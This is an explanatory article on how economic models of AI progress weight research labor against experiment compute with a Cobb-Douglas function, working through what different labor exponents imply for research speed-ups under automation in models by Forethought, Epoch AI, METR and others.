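# Cobb-Douglas weights on research labor and experiment compute in models of AI progress

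## Research labor, experiment compute and the formula that combines them

Economic models of AI progress need a measure of how much research a laboratory does, and most use a single number. Research on AI software has two main inputs: the thinking of researchers and the computing power they use to test ideas. A common way to combine them is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to an exponent and multiplies the results. Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted it to American manufacturing in the 1920s, with workers and machines as the inputs. The exponent on labor, α, matters little while both inputs grow together, but it matters a great deal if AI systems take over the thinking and the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed. In that case, research speeds up almost in proportion to the thinking if α is close to 1, and hardly at all if α is close to 0.

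"Software" has a broad meaning in this literature. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses it for every source of AI progress except additional compute, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning, the tools built around a model and the techniques applied when it runs. Modelers usually measure software progress by efficiency. If this year's methods reach last year's performance with a third of the training compute, software has improved threefold.

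### What researchers and experiments contribute

Researchers think up changes to a model or its training and decide which to test. Experiments, which require compute, show whether the changes work. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, illustrate the need for experiments by imagining infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, the researcher known for OpenAI's early GPT models. Even they could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because training runs take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

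One input can partly substitute for the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) describe how a laboratory with more research labor can design its experiments more carefully, choose better ones, and learn more from small runs before it pays for large ones. They also give the skeptics' reply that ideas must eventually be tested using a lot of compute. How far the substitution goes is an empirical question, which a modeler answers by choosing α.

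Some models leave out experiments. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, includes a simple model that counts only the cognitive work of AI systems as research effort. It warns that this model overstates the case for runaway progress if experiments matter and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need.

AI systems that do research also run on chips. The compute that runs them while they think about research counts as labor, L, while experiment compute, C, is used to test the resulting ideas. Cunningham and colleagues separate the two by making inference compute, which runs trained models, a third input. This distinction made almost no difference a few years ago, but they note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.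 A laboratory could shift a good part of its compute from experiments to labor while keeping its total stock of chips constant. In the question about α, "compute fixed" means that C is fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity for a practical reason. If only that quantity affects how fast software improves, the record of human research can help predict what AI research will do. Otherwise a modeler would need a separate history of AI labor, which barely exists. Combining the inputs this way requires assuming that they all interact with the existing stock of software in the same way. The paper adopts this assumption to make the available data usable, but says elsewhere that the true form of the combination is not obvious because it depends on poorly understood differences between human and AI researchers.

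### The formula and its basic properties

Write L for research labor, C for experiment compute and R for the research input that they jointly produce. Then

R = L^α · C^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.

If α = ½, a laboratory with 100 researchers and 400 units of compute has a research input R equal to the square root of 100 × 400, which is 200. Doubling both inputs doubles R to 400. Doubling only the researchers raises R to about 283, an increase of 41%. The increase would also be 41% for a laboratory that went from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, or for one with ten times the compute per researcher. Unlike other rules for combining inputs, Cobb-Douglas gives a percentage change in labor the same percentage effect on R wherever the laboratory starts. For a 1% change, that effect is about α percent.

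In a Cobb-Douglas model, more labor always increases research output, however scarce compute becomes, and the increase has no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill point out, though, that raising labor alone increases output less than raising both inputs together.

The exponents add up to 1 by convention rather than as a substantive claim about research, because nobody observes R directly. If doubling all of a laboratory's inputs yields less than twice the progress, a modeler can account for the shortfall in the next equation, which turns R into progress. Cunningham and colleagues make this argument for their own version of R.

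The choice of units also matters little. Counting single chips instead of thousands of chips multiplies C by 1,000 in every year. At α = ½, this multiplies R by about 32 in every year, so comparisons between years don't change. Forethought puts explicit constants in front of L and C and sets them using the starting rate of progress.

Growth rates follow from taking logarithms. If g stands for the growth rate of whatever its subscript names, then

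g_R = α · g_L + (1−α) · g_C.

The growth rate of research input is an average of the growth rates of labor and compute, weighted by their exponents. Ho and Whitfill give continuous growth rates for OpenAI after November 2022 of about 1.3 a year for compute and about 0.85 for staff, equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.7 and staff by roughly 2.3 each year. These rates imply that research input grew at 1.08 a year if labor's exponent, α, is ½, and at 1.15 if it is ⅓.

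That difference is very small, which explains much of the trouble with this parameter. While labor and compute both grow fast, almost any α gives a similar history. In the extreme case, which occurs in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, staff and experiment compute both triple every year. The weights then drop out, because any weighted average of two equal growth rates is that same rate. Forecasts in which both inputs keep growing are similarly insensitive to the weights. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation organization METR, Thomas Kwa found that labor's share of the two exponents had only a modest effect on his forecast date, because automation was raising labor while outside investment was raising compute. This insensitivity disappears if compute is held constant.

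### From research input to the pace of progress

R measures effort. To turn effort into progress, most of these models borrow a law of motion that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in a whole economy. Applied to AI, with S for the level of software, it reads

g_S = a · R^λ · S^(−β),

where g_S is the growth rate of software and a is a constant that sets the scale.

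The parallelization penalty, λ, accounts for the limits of doing research in parallel. Teams working at the same time will partly duplicate each other's work, and some steps can't begin until others end. Forethought uses λ = 0.6 as its central value, so doubling research input raises the pace of software progress by about 52% instead of 100%.

The difficulty parameter, β, sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. At Forethought's central value of 0.25, each doubling of software lowers its growth rate by about 16% if research input stays constant, and a sixteenfold improvement halves it. Kwa uses a range of 0.3 to 1 for β. At 1, each doubling of software halves the growth rate.

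Steady progress therefore requires research input to keep rising. The rate of progress is constant when λ · g_R equals β · g_S, and software then doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research input. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, r.

Jones wrote his law for an economy in which the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill object that AI modelers apply it where inputs might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. They add that λ discounts parallel work but doesn't limit how much it can contribute, so with enough researchers the equation allows progress at any speed.

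"The effect of more labor" can mean the effect on research input or the effect on the pace of software progress. If research labor doubles while compute stays fixed, with α = ½ and λ = 0.6, research input rises by 41%, but the pace of software progress rises by only 23% because the crowding penalty also applies. The exponent on labor is α for the first effect and αλ for the second. Forethought calls αλ p, and it equals 0.3 here. A researcher who predicts that twice the staff would make progress 23% faster has therefore estimated αλ. Reading that estimate as α would put labor's weight at 0.3, when the model behind the answer has it at 0.5. The 23% is also only the immediate effect, because β begins to lower the growth rate as software improves.

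Modelers differ in where they apply λ. In its main model, Forethought applies the penalty to R as a whole. In a quick calculation elsewhere in the same paper, it applies the penalty only to the number of researchers working in parallel, and not to compute. Doubling both inputs then speeds up progress by 74%, compared with 52% in the main model. Doubling only the number of researchers speeds up progress by 23% in both versions, so the choice makes no difference when compute is fixed.

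### Notation in the main sources

The same quantities appear under different letters.

| Quantity | Symbol | Forethought | Ho and Whitfill | Whitfill and Wu | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of software | S | S | A | A | S |
| Labor exponent | α | α | 1 − ε_K | 1 − γ | α/(α+ζ) |
| Compute exponent | 1 − α | 1 − α | ε_K | γ | ζ/(α+ζ) |
| Parallelization penalty | λ | λ | λ | λ | α+ζ |
| Difficulty parameter | β | β | β | 1 − φ | β |

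Whitfill and Wu use γ in a CES function, and it equals the compute exponent only in the special case where that function reduces to Cobb-Douglas.

Kwa writes L^α · C^ζ with no separate λ, and his two exponents add up to between 0.8 and 1. If he draws 0.3 for labor and 0.6 for compute, his expression equals (L^⅓ · C^⅔)^0.9, where the outer exponent, 0.9, is the sum of his exponents and is equivalent to λ, and ⅓ is labor's share of that sum. His α of 0.3 already includes the crowding penalty and corresponds to Forethought's p. Comparing it with Forethought's α would make the two models look more different than they are.

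### Which exponent, and how anyone would know

Estimates of α still differ after conversion. Forethought uses ½ as its central value, Ho and Whitfill arrive at about ⅓, and Kwa gives a range of 0.12 to 0.35. With compute fixed, a tenfold increase in labor would roughly triple research input if α is ½, but raise it by only about a third if α is 0.12.

Past growth doesn't settle this, for the reason already given, and data on output are also limited. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, not a series of changes they could compare with changes in staff and chips. A case in which one input changes and the other doesn't would help. They propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random and seeing how much each group discovers. They would also test how well algorithms found in small training runs carry over to large ones, since compute is less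 of a constraint if small experiments are informative. The second test is difficult because checking an algorithm at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which few organizations can afford.

Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to randomize labor as well as compute, but concede that this is expensive. Using AI labor instead of human labor would make the trial cheaper. A laboratory could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

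Those three answers would be enough to work out α. Suppose a manager expects progress to be 1.2 times as fast with twice the researchers and 1.3 times as fast with twice the compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling both must then make progress 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 times as fast. α is labor's share of that combined gain, measured in logarithms, or 0.41. Since the combined gain equals 2^λ, λ is 0.64. The third answer is a check on the formula. If the manager says that doubling both would make progress 1.8 times as fast, the inputs complement each other more strongly than Cobb-Douglas allows, and no single α fits all three answers.

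Such answers would still be opinions about a situation the manager has never been in. Modelers have mostly had to rely on less direct evidence. Some split the weight evenly because they have no reason to do otherwise, some infer the weights from researchers' guesses about how their pace would change, and some look at how laboratories divide their spending between salaries and chips.

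## What the labor exponent does when only cognitive labor is automated

Suppose AI systems multiply a laboratory's research labor by m while its experiment compute stays the same. Research input then goes from L^α · C^(1−α) to (mL)^α · C^(1−α). Dividing the new value by the old one gives

R_new / R_old = m^α.

Compute and the laboratory's initial amount of labor cancel out, leaving only m and α. The table shows the factor by which research input rises for three values of m and four of α.

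| Labor multiplied by | α = ⅓ | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 900 | 9.7 | 30 | 59 | 200 |

The first exponent is roughly Ho and Whitfill's estimate, and the second is Forethought's central value. The two higher exponents apply to research that depends more on thinking than on experiments.

Disagreement about α matters more when m is large. With ten times the labor, the highest exponent in the table gives 2.8 times as much research input as the lowest, and with 900 times the labor it gives 21 times as much. An error of 0.1 in α changes research input by about a quarter at m = 10 and by a factor of about two at m = 900. A rough value of α may be enough to predict what happens when a laboratory doubles its staff, but it leaves the effect of full automation very uncertain.

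Multiplying research input by k requires k^(1/α) times as much labor. Doubling research input therefore takes 8 times as much labor at α = ⅓, 4 times at 0.5, 3.2 times at 0.6 and 2.4 times at 0.78. A tenfold increase takes 1,000 times as much labor at α = ⅓, 100 times at 0.5 and 19 times at 0.78.

Another way to judge the labor exponent α is to calculate how much each worker contributes. If labor grows 900-fold and compute stays fixed, each worker has 1/900 of the compute that a researcher used to have. At α = 0.5, total research input rises 30-fold, so each worker contributes 1/30 of what a researcher used to contribute. At α = ⅓, each contributes about 1/93, and at α = 0.78, between 1/5 and 1/4. Anyone who doubts that a researcher could do a fifth of the usual work with 1/900 of the usual compute has a reason to reject α = 0.78, at least for changes this large.

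The result m^α also holds only if running the AI researchers takes no chips away from experiments. If the laboratory moves a fraction x of its experiment compute to them, research input changes by a factor of m^α · (1−x)^(1−α). At α = 0.5, moving half the experiment compute reduces research input by 29%, so a 900-fold increase in labor raises research input 21-fold instead of 30-fold. The loss is larger when α is smaller. At α = ⅓, it is 37%, and the increase in research input falls from 9.7-fold to 6.1-fold.

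### More workers or faster workers

A 30-fold rise in research input doesn't make software progress 30 times as fast, because of the parallelization penalty, λ. The size of the penalty depends on whether AI supplies more researchers or researchers who think faster. Thirty researchers working in parallel incur the penalty, but one researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can still do the steps in order, each building on the last.

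The short calculation by Forethought that applies λ only to the number of researchers leaves their speed unpenalized. If n AI systems replace each human researcher and each thinks s times as fast as a human, the pace of software progress rises by a factor of

n^(αλ) · s^α.

In Forethought's scenario, AI has fully automated AI research. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, each equally capable and thinking 30 times as fast, so total cognitive labor rises 900-fold. At Forethought's central values, α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the extra researchers contribute a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and their greater speed contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15.

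Forethought's web page misprints the first exponent, αλ, as α^λ. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, αλ is 0.3, and 30^0.3 is 2.8, which matches the stated result. The printed exponent, α^λ, is 0.66, and 30^0.66 is 9.4.

The 15-fold figure is sensitive to α. With α = ⅓ and everything else unchanged, the two factors are 2.0 and 3.1, and the speed-up is about 6. With α = 0.6, the factors are 3.4 and 7.7, and the speed-up is about 26. The speed-up is also sensitive to how the 900-fold increase is divided between number and speed, as the next table shows. In each column, AI labor that does 900 times as much thinking replaces one human researcher.

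| α | 900 AI systems at human speed | 30 AI systems at 30 times human speed | One AI system at 900 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 3.9 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.7 | 15 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 26 | 59 |
| 0.78 | 24 | 70 | 200 |

At α = 0.5, the same amount of thinking speeds up progress 8-fold if it all comes from extra researchers and 30-fold if it all comes from faster thinking. The last column is m^α because the penalty never applies there.

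Leaving speed unpenalized is generous, because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast still waits a week for a week-long experiment. The formula accounts for the amount of compute but not for how long an experiment takes. A laboratory could fill the wait by running several lines of research at once, but it would then be working in parallel again.

Forethought assumes that software has recently been doubling every three months, in units explained below. A 15-fold speed-up would shorten that to about six days. The doubling time would be about 15 days at α = ⅓ and three to four days at α = 0.6. Overall AI progress would speed up less, because Forethought attributes half of recent progress to growing compute, which stops growing in its scenario, and only half to software. A 15-fold speed-up in software would therefore make overall progress about 7.5 times as fast. At α = ⅓, overall progress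 would be about 3 times as fast.

The size of m depends partly on how "full automation" is defined. Forethought notes that it could mean anything from a 10-fold increase in cognitive labor to a 100,000-fold one. At α = 0.5, research input would rise about 3-fold in the first case and more than 300-fold in the second. Forethought chose a value in between because both extremes make for a poor forecast. With a weak definition, the transition starts slowly, and the model leaves out growth in compute that would add a lot to it. With a strong definition, much of the software progress of interest happens before the simulation begins.

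It also suggests checking intuition with the reverse scenario, in which a frontier laboratory has one-thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking at one-thirtieth of normal speed. The same formula implies that its progress would be 15 times slower at α = 0.5 and 6 times slower at α = ⅓. A reader who thinks that such a laboratory would almost stop making progress should favor a higher exponent. However, this laboratory has far too much compute for its staff, whereas automation produces one with far too little. Cobb-Douglas assumes that the two cases are symmetric, which they may not be.

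The 15-fold figure is one of several estimates that Forethought collects, most of which rely on researchers' opinions instead of a formula. Forethought's simulations sample the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It set the median below most of its estimates partly because weaker AI systems would have found some of the easy improvements before full automation arrived.

### Where the penalty applies

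In the equation behind Forethought's simulations, λ applies to all of R, so multiplying labor by m multiplies the pace of progress by m^(αλ), whether the labor comes from more researchers or faster ones. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, 900 times the labor speeds up progress by a factor of 900^0.3, or about 7.7. The paper therefore supports a speed-up of either 15 or 7.7 for the same scenario and parameters.

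The difference comes entirely from thinking speed, which the main equation discounts as if faster thinking led to as much duplicated work as a larger staff.

The two calculations agree if labor is measured in equivalent parallel copies. Forethought counts an improvement as one doubling of software if it speeds up progress as much as doubling the number of parallel copies of an AI system would, even if the improvement actually makes the AI think faster. In the short calculation, thinking 30 times as fast is equivalent to having 30^(1/0.6), or about 290, times as many copies. Thirty fast systems per researcher are then equivalent to about 8,700 ordinary-speed copies, and 8,700^0.3 is 15. So the main equation also gives 15 if m is the equivalent number of parallel copies. It gives 7.7 if m is the total amount of thinking, which Forethought describes as 900 times larger.

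Where λ goes also changes what an exponent of 0.5 means. If the penalty falls only on the number of researchers, the pace of progress depends on headcount raised to 0.3 and on compute raised to 0.5. These exponents add up to 0.8. Rewriting the short calculation so that the exponents inside R add up to 1, as usual, gives

headcount^0.3 · C^0.5 = (headcount^0.375 · C^0.625)^0.8.

Labor's exponent is now 0.375 and λ is 0.8, but the predictions for headcount and compute are unchanged. A modeler who reports α = 0.5 with the penalty on headcount and one who reports α = 0.375 with the penalty on everything may agree completely about what more staff and more chips would do. In that case, most of the gap between 0.5 and Ho and Whitfill's ⅓ would come from where the penalty is applied rather than from a disagreement about research.

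Applying the penalty to everything is more common. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also raises all of research output to the power λ, although his model has no experiment compute. There is a case for penalizing compute as well as labor when extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, since simultaneous experiments can duplicate each other and can't build on each other's results. The case is weaker when extra chips make each experiment larger or faster.

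The value of λ is no better established than its position. Forethought says it knows of no good evidence for 0.6. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses ¾ to estimate technological progress across the whole economy. Using ¾ in the example above, with α still 0.5, raises the 15-fold speed-up to about 20 and the 7.7-fold one to about 13.

A constant λ may also be wrong for an increase this large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a fast-growing population of AI researchers would first take on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. The remaining tasks would be harder to divide, so the penalty would get worse as the number of researchers grew. A λ that fits a laboratory going from 1,000 people to 2,000 would then overstate the gain from 30 or 900 times as many workers.

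Even with λ constant, the penalty greatly increases the labor needed for a given speed-up. Doubling the pace of progress by adding researchers alone takes 2^(1/(αλ)) times as many researchers. With λ = 0.6, that is about 10 times as many at α = 0.5 and 32 times as many at α = ⅓. Doubling research input takes 4 and 8 times as many, respectively.

### When AI automates only some research tasks

Full automation lets labor grow as fast as a laboratory can add AI systems. Until then, the tasks that still need people limit the gain. In Kwa's timelines model for METR, AI can perform a fraction f of research tasks during this stage, and people concentrate on the remaining 1 − f.

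Suppose 100 researchers divide their time evenly among all the tasks in AI research, and AI then takes over half of the tasks. The same 100 people now have half as many tasks to do, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. If AI takes over 90%, each remaining task gets ten times as much. In general the labor multiplier is 1/(1−f), and research input rises by a factor of

(1/(1−f))^α.

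The multiplier 1/(1−f) is known in computing as Amdahl's law, which describes how the slow part of a job limits the gain from speeding up the rest. The table applies it at labor exponents of 0.12 and 0.35, the ends of Kwa's range, and at Forethought's 0.5.

| Share of tasks automated | Labor multiplier | α = 0.12 | α = 0.35 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
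| 99% | 100 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 10 |

Automating the first 90% of tasks multiplies labor by ten, and so does going from 90% to 99%. At any of these exponents, half-automated research is only modestly more productive than research without AI. The formula has no finite value at f = 1. Kwa avoids the problem by assuming that automation approaches 100% without reaching it, which he describes as conservative.

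He also assumes that AI performs the automated tasks so fast that they never delay the rest, which is why the speed and number of AI systems don't appear in the formula. And he assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another at all. If AI writes code but people choose the experiments, a thousand times as much code doesn't make up for a shortage of well-chosen experiments.

Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses", based on other timelines models and on asking around. He doesn't derive the ranges for his exponents separately, so they are evidence of what one informed modeler finds plausible. He keeps the Cobb-Douglas form partly because the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he forecasts.

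Since Kwa's exponents already include the parallelization penalty, the effect on the pace of progress is smaller than the table suggests. The midpoints of his ranges are 0.235 for labor's share of the two exponents and 0.9 for their sum, so the exponent on labor is about 0.21. Automating 90% of tasks then makes progress 1.6 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 2.6 times as fast. Kwa estimates that between 25% and 50% of tasks were automated in January 2026, which is equivalent to multiplying labor by 1.33 to 2. At the midpoint exponent, this would have made software progress only 6% to 16% faster than without AI.

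Because labor has so little weight, rising compute drives most of the growth in his forecast. He assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. At the midpoint values, compute's exponent is about 0.69, so one year of that growth nearly doubles the pace of progress before any slowdown from harder problems. That is more than the laboratory would gain from automating 90% of its research tasks. If compute were fixed, the low exponent on labor would limit all the growth he forecasts.

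Kwa's rule also gives the lowest result for a given f, because it allows no substitution between tasks. Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, uses a more general rule. Write σ_T for how easily more work on one research task makes up for less work on another, with 0 meaning not at all. This is a separate question from how easily labor replaces compute. Tadepalli models only the thinking done by people and AI systems, so his research output corresponds to L here. However much AI labor becomes available, it can't multiply L by more than

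(1−f)^(−1/(1−σ_T)), for σ_T below 1.

At σ_T = 0 the limit is Kwa's 1/(1−f), and it rises steeply as tasks become easier to substitute. With 90% of tasks automated, it is 10 at σ_T = 0 and about 32 at σ_T = ⅓, the value implied by the AI Futures Model, a larger forecasting model that Kwa set out to simplify. Tadepalli takes his central value, σ_T = 0.61, from an Epoch AI model of automation, and it gives a limit of about 370. In a Cobb-Douglas function with α = 0.5, these three limits raise research input by factors of 3.2, 5.6 and 19.

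The assumption about tasks can matter as much as the exponent on labor. At α = ⅓ and σ_T = 0.61, automating 90% of tasks could raise research input about 7-fold, more than twice the multiple that Kwa's formula gives at α = 0.5. Two forecasters could therefore predict the same speed-up, one using Kwa's formula with a high α and the other using a low α but allowing substitution between tasks.

These limits assume unlimited AI labor. If AI systems instead supply 900 times as much labor as the human staff, with 90% of tasks still automated and σ_T = 0.61, Tadepalli's full formula gives a labor multiplier of about 200, below the limit of 370. Under Kwa's assumption of no substitution, the multiplier would already be at its limit of 10. The evidence on σ_T is thin. Tadepalli's range runs from 0 to 0.83, and some of the estimates behind it measure substitution between workers and capital across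 the economy rather than between tasks in an AI laboratory.

### From reported productivity gains to research speed

In Kwa's model, the labor multiplier 1/(1−f) equals researchers' productivity gain from AI, or uplift, so he suggests asking lab employees about their uplift as one way to estimate f. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and roughly 4 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. They consider the size of these gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

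A fourfold gain in researcher productivity, taken at face value, corresponds to automating 75% of tasks under Kwa's assumptions. It would double research input at α = 0.5. With λ = 0.6, a company that truthfully reported such a gain would see its software progress speed up by only about 52%, or 32% if α = ⅓.

Code output is a less direct measure of researcher uplift. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a report by Favaro and Clark that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR's interactive calculation, *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, converts an eightfold rise in code into a researcher uplift of about 2.8.

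That figure hardly depends on how well coding substitutes for the rest of a researcher's work, because two effects nearly cancel. If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend less of their time on coding as it gets faster. AI must then have made each hour of coding more than eight times as productive to explain the observed eightfold rise in code output, but the additional code is worth less without more of the other work. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend more hours coding, which explains part of the rise. AI has then sped up coding by less than eightfold, but a given speedup is worth more.

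With experiment compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 multiplies research input by 1.7 at α = 0.5 and by 1.4 at α = ⅓. After the parallelization penalty (λ = 0.6), eight times as much code would make software progress about 37% faster at α = 0.5 and 23% faster at α = ⅓.

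## Equal weights, and models that count only one input

A modeler can avoid choosing α by leaving out one input. Counting only researchers amounts to setting α to 1, so 900 times the labor produces 900 times the research input. Counting only experiment compute amounts to setting α to 0, so the same increase in labor adds nothing. Some published models count only researchers and others count only compute, partly for convenience.

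### Labor-only models

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* replaces R in Jones's law of motion with a single measure of effort. Once AI has automated all research, effort equals the AI systems' efficiency multiplied by the stock of compute that runs them. Better software then increases effort, which improves software further. With compute fixed, the growth rate rises without limit if λ is greater than β.

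In this model, compute is used only to run the AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has the same structure, with AI labor equal to compute times efficiency. Doubling the chips doubles the number of researchers but adds no experiments, because the model doesn't include them. The paper calls its result "something of a lower bound" because it counts gains in efficiency and leaves out gains in intelligence. Leaving out experiments has the opposite effect, so the result could also be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also uses research labor as its only input, and progress in its model accelerates if λ exceeds β. If labor had an exponent of ½ and compute were held fixed, λ would have to be more than twice β.

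One reason for counting only labor is that headcounts are available. Epoch AI measured effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older branches of computer science by the number of different authors publishing relevant work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used the number of human researchers in the field. Tadepalli uses the number of laboratory staff, whose logarithm he takes to be growing by 0.86 a year.

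Epoch AI's best data, which come from the chess program Stockfish, are an exception. They measure effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed code changes. Each test is an experiment that uses computing time, so the count reflects the supply of both ideas and compute. The estimate Epoch AI weights most heavily is therefore not purely a labor estimate, although the model that uses it has no separate input for experiments.

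A headcount model attributes to researchers progress that growing compute helped to produce. Epoch AI warns that it therefore overstates the case for a software singularity, meaning runaway progress with a fixed stock of chips. Tadepalli's figures can show how large the error might be. He puts growth in AI efficiency at 0.92 a year, which is 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of staff. If experiment compute was growing at 1.3 a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill give for OpenAI's compute, and the two inputs have equal exponents, then research input grew at 1.08 a year and each doubling of it produced 0.85 doublings of efficiency. Doubling labor alone would produce half of that, or 0.43, so the headcount figure would be 2.5 times too high once compute stopped growing.

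In general, the labor-only model overstates the long-run return to labor by a factor of

1 + ((1−α)/α) · (g_C/g_L).

With the same growth rates, the factor is about 2 if the true α is 0.6 and about 4 if it is ⅓.

Labor-only models can be justified by more than convenience. Forethought's paper on automation leaves experiments out of its main calculation and treats fixed compute as a separate obstacle, which limits how many experiments a laboratory can run in parallel. The paper's answer to this obstacle is that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute an experiment needs. If each doubling of software, S, halves that requirement, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. AI labor and the number of experiments then both grow in proportion to S, and research input grows as S^α · S^(1−α), which equals S. The feedback is as strong as in a labor-only model, whatever the value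 of α. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson calls the shortage of compute one of the strongest objections to such an explosion, but concludes that there is a good chance it won't slow progress until the late stages.

How well this defense works depends on which experiments matter. Forethought itself says, in its paper on the size of the explosion, that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a state-of-the-art model. If researchers keep testing ideas on the largest models they can train, better software will improve the models they test but won't let them run many more tests. The defense also doesn't cover the initial jump in labor. On the day AI systems replace the research staff, labor might rise 900-fold while each experiment still needs as much compute as it did the day before. Research input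 then rises by a factor of 900^α, and a labor-only model gets that increase wrong unless α is close to 1.

### The compute-only model

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go to the other extreme. They study how METR's time horizon would change if compute grew more slowly. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time.

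In one model, AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete half the time) depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The algorithms improve at a rate that depends only on experiment compute and on how hard further improvements are to find. Given steady exponential growth in the horizon from 2019 to 2025, and in OpenAI's research compute over roughly the same years, the model implies that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. Using OpenAI's projections of its own spending, the model predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend.

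They left labor out because they find it plausible that compute is the main bottleneck, and because the assumption simplifies the algebra. They also say that the assumption rules out a software-only singularity from the start, since extra labor, human or artificial, can't speed up progress in their model. They intend their forecast to hold only if compute is nearly the only bottleneck, or until such a singularity begins. Citing the forecast as evidence against one would therefore be circular.

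Their experimental check doesn't test the assumption either. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and the training compute varies. The horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute on logarithmic scales, and a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. This supports the part of the model that turns compute into ability, but it can't show what produces better algorithms, because the algorithms didn't change. One of the two steady trends has also become doubtful, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

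In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labor with a Cobb-Douglas function. If staff and compute growth slow together, because both depend on the same investment, the original result holds for any value of α. If staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

That calculation seems to contain a slip. It uses 0.67 as the exponent on labor and cites Ho and Whitfill, who put about two-thirds on compute and one-third on labor. The slip hardly changes the answer: if compute had been growing at 1.3 a year, halving its growth would reduce horizon growth by 43% with a labor exponent of 0.67 and by 47% with a labor exponent of ⅓.

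The same two exponents produce very different results for automation. With compute fixed, 900 times the labor raises research input about 95-fold at α = 0.67 and 9.7-fold at α = ⅓. In the compute-only model, it produces no increase. Leaving labor out is a reasonable shortcut for forecasting the effects of a slowdown in chips, but not for estimating the effects of replacing researchers with AI.

### Where equal weights come from

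In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden use a central value of ½ for α because they assume that cognitive labor accounts for half of software progress. They give no source for this assumption. Their separate assumption that software accounts for half of all AI progress is unrelated to α.

Davidson had already given experiments a role in a 2023 report on the speed of AI takeoff for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Its economic model assigned a fixed fraction of tasks to capital, meaning machines and equipment that neither people nor AI systems can replace. In software research, the chips that run experiments took the place of capital. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists effective compute as an input alongside capital and labor, so the model separated the chips that run AI systems from those that run experiments.

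The 2023 model combined these inputs with CES functions, under which a shortage of one input can cap output. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labor with no additional capital would raise economic output about 6-fold and the pace of hardware research about 100-fold. The 2025 paper kept the idea of two inputs but combined them with a Cobb-Douglas function, which has no such cap. Its exponent of ½ could not have come directly from the 2023 model, because a CES function has no fixed exponent on labor except in the special case where it reduces to Cobb-Douglas.

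### The case for one half

The best argument for an intermediate value of α, the weight on research labor, is that both extremes are hard to believe. If α were 1, a laboratory could sell the chips it uses for experiments and lose no progress, and if α were 0, it could do the same by dismissing its researchers. Laboratories spend heavily on both, which would make little sense at either extreme. This argument rules out values very close to 0 or 1 but leaves a wide range between them.

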